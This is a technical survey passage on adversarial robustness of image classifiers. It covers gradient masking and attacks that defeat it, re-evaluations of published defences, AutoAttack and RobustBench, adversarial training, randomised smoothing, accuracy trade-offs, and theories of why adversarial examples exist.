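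To find that perturbation, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Because g(x) is close to x, its slope is about 1 on average, which gives

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g(x) does not resemble x, the attacker chooses another smooth function that behaves like g. The attack still runs the image through g to get the model's answer, and uses the smooth function only to calculate the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function for both the answer and the gradient, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

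Masking can also happen without a step function. Defensive distillation, an early defence by Papernot and colleagues, trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and removes the constant at test time, which makes the logits very large. If the right class's logit is 10 higher than another's, the softmax makes the other class's probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, times that of the right class. If the logits are multiplied by 100, this ratio becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2016 with attacks that use logits instead of probabilities. Dividing the logits by a large constant before computing the loss also restores the gradient.

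### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the original papers' threat models, the team's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table lists four of these defences.

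| Defence | Dataset | What it does to the image | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | compresses it, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | changes its size and position at random | 33% | 0% |
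| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | moves it towards a more probable image, using a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding passes each pixel value through a set of step functions. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 1% at half the perturbation size the defence was claimed to withstand.

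Random resizing has a usable gradient, but the gradient changes with each random draw, so a perturbation that works for one size and position may fail for the next. The attacker can instead follow the average gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the defence, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Expectation over Transformation reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

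PixelDefend repeats a computation many times before classifying the image. The gradient has to pass back through every repetition and can shrink to zero. BPDA avoids this by skipping the repetitions when it calculates the gradient.

The attackers could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the two remaining defences, both of which train on adversarial examples. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' network, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a masking defence to adversarial training could reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was reported to keep 80% accuracy, but it kept only 30% under the new attack, less than adversarial training alone. Its training examples came from an attack that the encoding had weakened, so it never learned to resist stronger attacks.

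### Thirteen defences after the warning

These results changed how researchers tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all from papers that had reported adaptive attacks. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. The researchers chose the defences to cover different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate across the field, but they chose them before knowing the outcomes and reported every one.

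One of the thirteen defences, by Verma and Swami, borrows error-correcting codes from telecommunications. It gives each class a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and trains a separate network to predict each bit. The model picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string. An attacker should have to fool several differently trained networks at once. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks within an L_infinity bound of 0.031, or 8 brightness levels.

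Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the paper also reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the classifier can only guess among ten classes. Verma and Swami had taken the falling accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but it was still far above the 10% expected from guessing.

The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. A sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs. At an input of 20, its output differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that output to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero.

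Tramèr and colleagues built their attack entirely from well-known techniques. They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm from the attack's calculation and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's comparison of logits, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started each search from five random points, and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if later steps lost it. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

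Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to mask its gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can abruptly change which values are kept. Its reported accuracy was 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

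An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd* tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise and measuring how far the logits moved. It could detect PGD's examples because their confidence was unusually high, and the Carlini-Wagner attack's because they lie just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the answer. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even under added noise. The detector, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, detected none of these images.

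Copying an attack from an earlier paper is often not enough to break a new defence. One defence produced logits near 0 for the winning class and near −200 for the others, which resembled the effect of defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant, as is done when attacking distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The new defence assigns each class a fixed point and picks the class whose point is closest to the network's output. An attack designed to move the output directly towards a wrong class's point lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

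None of these mistakes depends on the norm. One of the thirteen defences was designed against L_0 changes, and it failed when the attackers included its preprocessing step in the gradient calculation. In each case, the defenders had treated a failed search for adversarial examples as evidence that few existed. That inference is weak when there are too many possible inputs to search completely. Small rotations and shifts are an exception, because a tester can try them all.

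### Checks on an evaluation

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the problem may lie in the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues therefore compiled a checklist of tests that can reveal such problems. Several of the tests compare two attacks, one of which should do at least as well as the other.

| What should happen | What it suggests if it does not |
|---|---|
| Many small steps succeed more often than one large step | the iterative search is getting stuck |
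| White-box attacks beat transfer and query attacks | the gradients are masked |
| Random sampling finds no adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | the gradient attack is missing easy targets |
| A larger budget lowers accuracy, eventually to the level of guessing or below | the attack cannot use the room it has |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | the attack stopped too early |
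| The attack succeeds when the tester removes the defence or fixes its randomness | the attack itself is faulty |

The fourth check exposed the weakness of the defence based on error-correcting codes. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing results with known limits. The L_0 defence reportedly had over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, but changing 25 is enough to make people see a different digit, so the original label may no longer be correct.

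Passing every check does not establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues call the checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them mechanically. They expect some useless defences to pass, and note that Mądry and colleagues' defence, one of the strongest they knew, did not meet every recommendation.

They also ask authors to release their code and trained models, because anyone re-testing a defence must otherwise rebuild it first. Rebuilding the nine ICLR defences took five times as long as evaluating their security. This extra work helps explain why weak claims could go unrefuted for a while. Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one re-tested earlier proposals.

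### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning by hand. It runs four attacks.

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, reducing it when progress stalls. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-T uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant, as distillation in effect does, makes no difference.
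- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that takes the image across the boundary into a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack for a given dataset, norm and budget. It restricts entries to models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude the main methods that hid the gradients in the ICLR defences. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard can record the lower accuracy.

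AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Three of its attacks need informative gradients, and Square Attack needs scores that show whether a change has helped. A defender can hide small changes in the scores by rounding the outputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models also defeated most gradient-free attacks as of 2019. A fixed test is not tailored to the weak point of a new design, and designers can adjust a defence until it passes. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

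In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion by asking whether language models could break defences without human help. Their best agent broke 75% of defences written in the style of homework exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The system that did better on the exercises did worse on research code, so success on the first was a poor guide to success on the second. These scores are for models from early 2025, but they already show that software could automate some of the work.

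### A claim from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers trained by trial and error. The network picks a label partly at random and receives a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD with an L_2 budget of 7.0, compared with 5% for the same design trained normally. Clean accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%. The new network's gradients were smaller, and their direction changed erratically from step to step.

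The paper's own results fail several of the checks. Raising the L_2 budget from 0.5 to 7.0 reduced the network's accuracy only from 71% to 56%. A black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, reduced it to 8%, far lower than the white-box attack did. ResNet-18, a larger undefended network, also kept 46% accuracy under the same PGD attack. Zou and colleagues attributed this to the smoother representations of deeper networks, but with so large a budget, a weak attack is the more likely explanation.

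Comparing accuracy under the two norms is a stricter test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most ε gives a perturbation with an L_2 length of at most ε√3072, or about 55ε. Each L_2 ball in the table below contains the whole L_infinity ball in the same row, so accuracy over the L_2 ball cannot be higher than accuracy over the L_infinity ball.

| L_infinity budget | Accuracy under L_infinity PGD | L_2 budget of a ball that contains it | Accuracy under L_2 PGD |
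|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 0.5 | 71.2% |
| 4/255 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

If both sets of tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy at an L_2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.2%, and the headline figure of 56% at 7.0 is too high by at least 50 percentage points. Zou and colleagues explain the gap between the norms by saying that L_infinity PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which discards the features that their training disrupts. This may well be why the L_infinity attack succeeded where the L_2 attack failed, but the adversarial examples it found also lie inside the L_2 ball.

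Zou and colleagues report that AutoAttack removes nearly all of the advantage of reinforcement learning alone, and conclude that the training hides adversarial examples without eliminating them. Their main proposal is to combine reinforcement learning with adversarial training. After all four AutoAttack components, the combination kept 32.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 15.1% and 14.0%.

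The combined version also shows signs of masking. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.9% under direct PGD but 22.6% on examples transferred from the ordinary adversarially trained network. Its lead under AutoAttack could reflect real robustness, gradients that still weaken three of the four attacks, or both. Zou and colleagues leave it to future work to try attacks designed for their method, such as one that averages the erratic gradients over many nearby images.

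## How robust are the best models, and at what cost?

Two kinds of defence have held up under re-testing. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a vote, and comes with a proof that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the result. Adversarial training works better against the sizes of change researchers usually test, but the best networks still misclassify more than a third of ImageNet photographs under attack. They also make more mistakes on unmodified photographs than ordinary networks do.

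### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues into practice. Nobody can compute the exact maximum loss in the norm ball for a large network, so training uses a short PGD attack to approximate it. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. From a random point in the ball around each image, run PGD for a few steps against the current network.
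3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, and change the parameters slightly to lower it.

The attack has to start afresh for every batch, because examples that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so. Many groups now use a loss called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

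J(θ, x, y) + β · D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. In the second, D measures how far an attack moves the predicted probabilities, and a larger β puts more weight on robustness.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Each PGD step needs a forward pass to get the loss and a backward pass to get the slope of the loss for every pixel. An ordinary training step needs both, plus the slope for every parameter. These three calculations take roughly equal amounts of computation, so an attack step takes about two thirds as much as an ordinary training step. Ten attack steps and the update that follows take nearly eight times as much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the figure at nine in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using a loss that also includes the clean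 image.

On ImageNet, researchers save compute by using fewer attack steps in training. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used three, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used two. By the same count, training then takes about 3 and 2.3 times as much compute as usual, respectively. A network trained against a weak attack could learn to resist only that attack, so both groups tested their networks with the stronger AutoAttack.

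### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and that certified methods give a lower bound. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its best-known form in 2019, can certify a classifier of any size because it treats the classifier as a black box.

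Let f be the original classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to every value of the image and gives the answer that f would give most often:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + η) = c is largest

Suppose f gives class A with probability p when the noise is centred on x. An attacker then moves the image by δ, which moves the centre of the noise. Since p is an average over a whole cloud of noisy images, and the old and new clouds overlap, the probability cannot fall suddenly. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. The probability of A is then

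Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half, so that A still wins the vote, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64. No change with an L_2 length below 0.64 can alter the answer, whichever attack produces it.

An L_2 guarantee implies only a weak L_infinity guarantee. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by ε gives an L_2 length of about 388ε, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to L_infinity changes of up to about 0.42/255. This is less than half a brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The certificate is still useful against changes to fewer values, and covers any one-level change to up to about 18% of the image's values.

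A certificate for the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need a radius of about 6.1. The defender must estimate p by classifying noisy copies of the image. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ. A radius of 6.1 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, more than the whole range from black to white, which would leave little of the picture for f to recognise.

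The guarantee applies to the vote, not to f itself. As PRBench's results showed, an ordinary network can classify nearly all noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example close by. Smoothing removes the effect of such isolated errors, but each certified answer takes thousands of passes through the network. Certified figures are also lower bounds, which Croce and colleagues note often understate robustness considerably, especially for networks trained without regard to certification.

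### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues brought adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016. Liu and colleagues later ran AutoAttack on several generations of adversarially trained networks, using the same 1,000 images and a budget of 4/255 for each. The networks included one from 2019 by Xie and colleagues, which uses feature denoising (layers that filter noise from its internal features), and later ones by Salman and colleagues (2020) and Debenedetti and colleagues (2022).

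| Network | Developers | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | Xie, 2019 | 67.0% | 48.8% | 41.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Salman, 2020 | 65.5% | 42.1% | 36.9% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | Salman, 2020 | 70.2% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| XCiT-L | Debenedetti, 2022 | 75.8% | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Liu, 2023 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Liu, 2023 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

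The feature-denoising network is at a disadvantage at the test budget because Xie and colleagues trained it for changes of up to 16/255. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 at 4/255, and it scored 46.7% at that budget, but the feature-denoising network did better at 8/255.

ResNets and ConvNeXts are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, while XCiT and Swin are transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of the image. Earlier studies disagreed about which family was more robust. The small gap between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L suggests that attention matters less than features the newer designs share, such as dividing the image into patches and using fewer normalisation layers.

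The table does not separate the effect of a network's design from that of its training. When Liu and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50, it scored 34.1%, below the network of Salman and colleagues, so their training was no improvement on that older design. But they did not train every network in the same way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, note that Liu and colleagues' ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. (Augmentation means altering the training images at random, for example by cropping or blending them.)

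Singh and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time. They used a small ConvNeXt whose first layers applied overlapping convolutions instead of splitting the image into separate patches.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| from random parameters, light augmentation, 50 passes through the data | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| starting from an ordinary trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
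| with heavy augmentation as well | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| with 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

Better training thus raised both clean and robust accuracy. An ordinary trained network has almost no robustness, but its clean loss is already low, which gives adversarial training a better starting point. Starting from a trained network also made heavy augmentation possible, whereas training failed when Singh and colleagues tried it from random parameters. A small vision transformer gained nothing from heavy augmentation. On 5,000 images, their best small network reached 50.2% robust accuracy and their best large one 56.3%.

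Liu and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of a small Swin network from 48.7% to 55.6% with a similar set of changes. Most of the gain, 5.2 points, came from Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They think Mixup helped by reducing overfitting, in which a network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones.

### The leading scores in 2026

The most widely used leaderboard for CIFAR-10 allows L_infinity changes of up to 8/255. In May 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first in the model tables of *RobustBench*, a software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. The leader in late 2020 had only 65.9% robust accuracy, according to an early edition of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. In that edition, the network of Mądry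 and colleagues had 44.0% and an ordinary network had 0%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different leader. It reports 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy for a network built with MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network. The RobustBench package tables list the same network at 73.1% robust accuracy. Neither source explains the difference, but RobustBench records the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found, so a stronger attack could account for it. If both figures describe the same network, the lower one is the better estimate. In the package tables, both MeanSparse networks on this leaderboard score lower than networks of the same design without MeanSparse.

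The same problem affects the ImageNet ranking. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse version of Swin-L first at 4/255, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, but that score also needs checking. Reznik and colleagues independently re-tested the plain Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, along with three other networks, on the original 1,000 images. They confirmed the published results, including 62.3% for Swin-L, though the small sample still leaves a sampling error of about three points.

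Both leading networks lose more than a fifth of their correct answers under attack. Swin-L's accuracy falls from 79.7% to 62.3%, so it keeps 78% of its correct answers, and the CIFAR-10 leader keeps 79%. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy for the new network but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. In July 2026, Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. For each model, he subtracted the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of the robust one, so a negative result means that the robust model does worse on unmodified images. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. (Some captions in the paper contradict its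 tables, which are the source of these figures.)

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
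| ImageNet, L_infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The choice of reference model doubles the apparent loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The best ordinary model, CoCa, reaches 91.0%, but it learned from images paired with text, which ImageNet lacks, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used only ImageNet data. Bunzel also made a comparison meant to exclude models with extra data, but CoCa remained the best model, presumably because its entry was mislabeled. Much of the 17.9-point gap therefore reflects differences in data and model design unrelated to adversarial training.

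Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but it may understate how much clean accuracy robust models lose. For many ImageNet models, Bunzel took the reference accuracy from an early published version, although better training has since produced more accurate ones. Recent robust models benefit from newer training methods, which may explain why one ImageNet model came out 0.4 points ahead of its reference. The average also includes old and weak models. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, compared with 73.1% for all 30.

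Liu and colleagues provide pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, tested on the full ImageNet validation set.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | −9.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | −5.8 |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 76.8% | −6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | −6.2 |
| ViT-B | 75.8% | 73.4% | −2.4 |

ViT-B, a vision transformer, seems to lose the least accuracy in exchange for robustness, but this is because it does poorly with ordinary training on ImageNet alone. An ordinary ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, reaches 84.6%, which widens the gap to 11.2 points. Part of that gap comes from the extra data.

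Isolating the effect of adversarial training requires pairs of models that share an architecture, data and training recipe, and differ only in whether the training images were attacked. These pairs come close to that, and they suggest that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 6 to 10 percentage points for most designs. For ConvNeXt-L, the error rate rises from 15.7% to 21.9%, or about 40% more mistakes. For someone choosing a model to deploy, the relevant comparison is between the robust model and the best ordinary one they can run, and that gap will usually be larger.

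Mixing the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network can recover some clean accuracy. In the RobustBench package tables, MixedNUTS, a hybrid of this kind for CIFAR-10, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. A robust WideResNet-70-16, the larger of the two designs it combines, has 93.3% and 70.7% on its own. Besides lower clean accuracy, robust models have a calibration problem. Croce and colleagues found them markedly underconfident, so their predicted probabilities understate how often they are right.

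### More data, synthetic images and larger models

Extra training images have brought some of the largest robustness gains on CIFAR-10. The RobustBench package tables include four versions of WideResNet-70-16, a network with 267 million parameters.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| with extra photographs (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
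| with synthetic images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| with synthetic images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first two versions come from the same paper, so they show the effect of extra photographs fairly directly. The later versions also differ in other training details. Synthetic images come from a generative model that imitates CIFAR-10, and RobustBench does not count them as extra data. Synthetic images also help small networks. An 18-layer ResNet trained with them scored 58.5%, slightly more than the far larger WideResNet trained without them.

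Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by FID, a score of how much synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, where zero means no measurable difference.

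According to the fitted formula, a larger computing budget should go about equally to a larger network and more synthetic images, if the images are good. With the worst generator, extra images helped less, and more of the budget should have gone to the network. The previous record holder, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, was too large for its dataset. It reached 70.7% robust accuracy, while a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images with the same computing budget reached 71.6%. The record of 73.7% took a larger network and about 300 million different synthetic images, roughly 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set.

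On ImageNet, larger networks have also been more robust. Liu and colleagues found that the small, base and large versions of Swin scored 55.6%, 57.3% and 62.3%. The effect of more data is less clear. Swin-B scored 57.4% when it started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, practically the same as when it started from random parameters, and Singh and colleagues also found no extra benefit from that dataset. However, both groups used the larger dataset only for ordinary training before adversarial training. They did not test whether adversarial training on millions of additional images would help, as it did on CIFAR-10.

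Scaling up ordinary training is no substitute for adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that those with more parameters or more training data were harder to fool. But they tested the models with masks, added objects, corruptions and changes of style, and did not search a norm ball for the worst change. Liu and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K made an ordinary ViT more robust to AutoAttack but made an ordinary Swin less robust.

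Scaling up adversarial training also seems to have a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The prediction extends a fitted curve to nearly a billion times the computation of their largest training run, and it is based on one family of networks. A better architecture or training method could change both the limit and the computation needed to approach it.

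They attribute the plateau to the attack altering some images so much that the original label no longer fits. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, average human accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. This supports their explanation but does not settle it, because the images came from an attack on one particular network. Attacking a different network would have produced different images and perhaps a different human score.

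## Why do adversarial examples exist?

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have adversarial examples. The proposed causes include the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, patterns in the training data, and the way networks store what they learn. More than one may contribute, and most of the relevant experiments used small images.

### Linearity

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. Designers build networks largely from parts that behave linearly because these are easy to train. As in a weighted sum, many tiny aligned changes to the input can then add up to a large change in the output. If this explanation is right, one gradient step should find most adversarial examples, and the same examples should fool different networks that learn similar weights for the same task. The one-step attack does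 work well on undefended networks, and adversarial examples do transfer between networks.

Other results fit the linear explanation less well. If the loss were truly linear, an attacker would gain nothing by taking more than one step, but 20 PGD steps cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by ten points more than one step did. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also object that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

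A classifier can be linear and take many pixels as input without being fragile. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a toy problem in which every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value. A linear classifier can label these images by adding up their 3,072 values and checking the sign of the sum. An attack that changes each value by up to ε moves the sum by at most 3,072ε, but the sum starts at least 3,072 × 0.9 away from zero, so the number of pixels cancels out and any attack with ε below 0.9 fails. A linear score is fragile only if it relies on patterns that are weak compared with ε, and linearity does not explain why a network would rely on such patterns.

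### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that adversarial examples are about as close to the original images as one should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images.

Suppose a flat decision boundary lies at an L_2 distance d from an image, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every value independently. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The noisy image crosses the boundary when this variable exceeds d, so the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ), with Φ defined as for randomised smoothing. Solving for the distance gives

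d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and d is about 0.23. The number of pixels does not affect this distance, but the noise typically has length σ√n, which is about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A classifier could therefore get 99% of noisy copies right at a distance of about 39 and still have an error 0.23 away, about 170 times closer.

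Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance PGD found was close to the prediction. In one case, noise of 0.08 made an ImageNet network label 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

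They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.1, the classifier could misclassify at most about 3 noisy copies in 10 million if half the copies were to be more than 0.5 from any error. The theorem covers only noisy copies, so a clean image could still have no error nearby. For clean images, the evidence is the measured fit to the formula.

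The results for defences mostly agree with this account. Adversarial training improved accuracy under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, while several ImageNet defences that only masked gradients did not improve it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception, because it resists small perturbations but is no more accurate in noise. Its boundary is far from flat, which explains the difference.

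Ilyas and colleagues object that this account does not explain why networks misclassify noisy images. It shows that two kinds of error go together, but not what causes them both.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

*Adversarial Spheres*, a 2018 paper by Gilmer and others, proved a similar result for the toy task of classifying which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier errs on a share μ of the sphere. Its errors are farthest from the other points if they form a single cap, and even then a typical point is only about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n from the cap. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 0.1%, that distance is 0.14, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. No architecture or training method can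 avoid this unless it eliminates errors altogether.

Other researchers proved comparable limits for other distributions, including in a paper titled "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" These proofs assume that the data spread out over many dimensions, as points on a sphere do, but photographs may not meet that assumption. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 effective dimensions. With n = 20, the sphere formula gives a distance of roughly 0.7, which is no longer small. Nakkiran's black and white images also show that a robust classifier can exist in thousands of dimensions.

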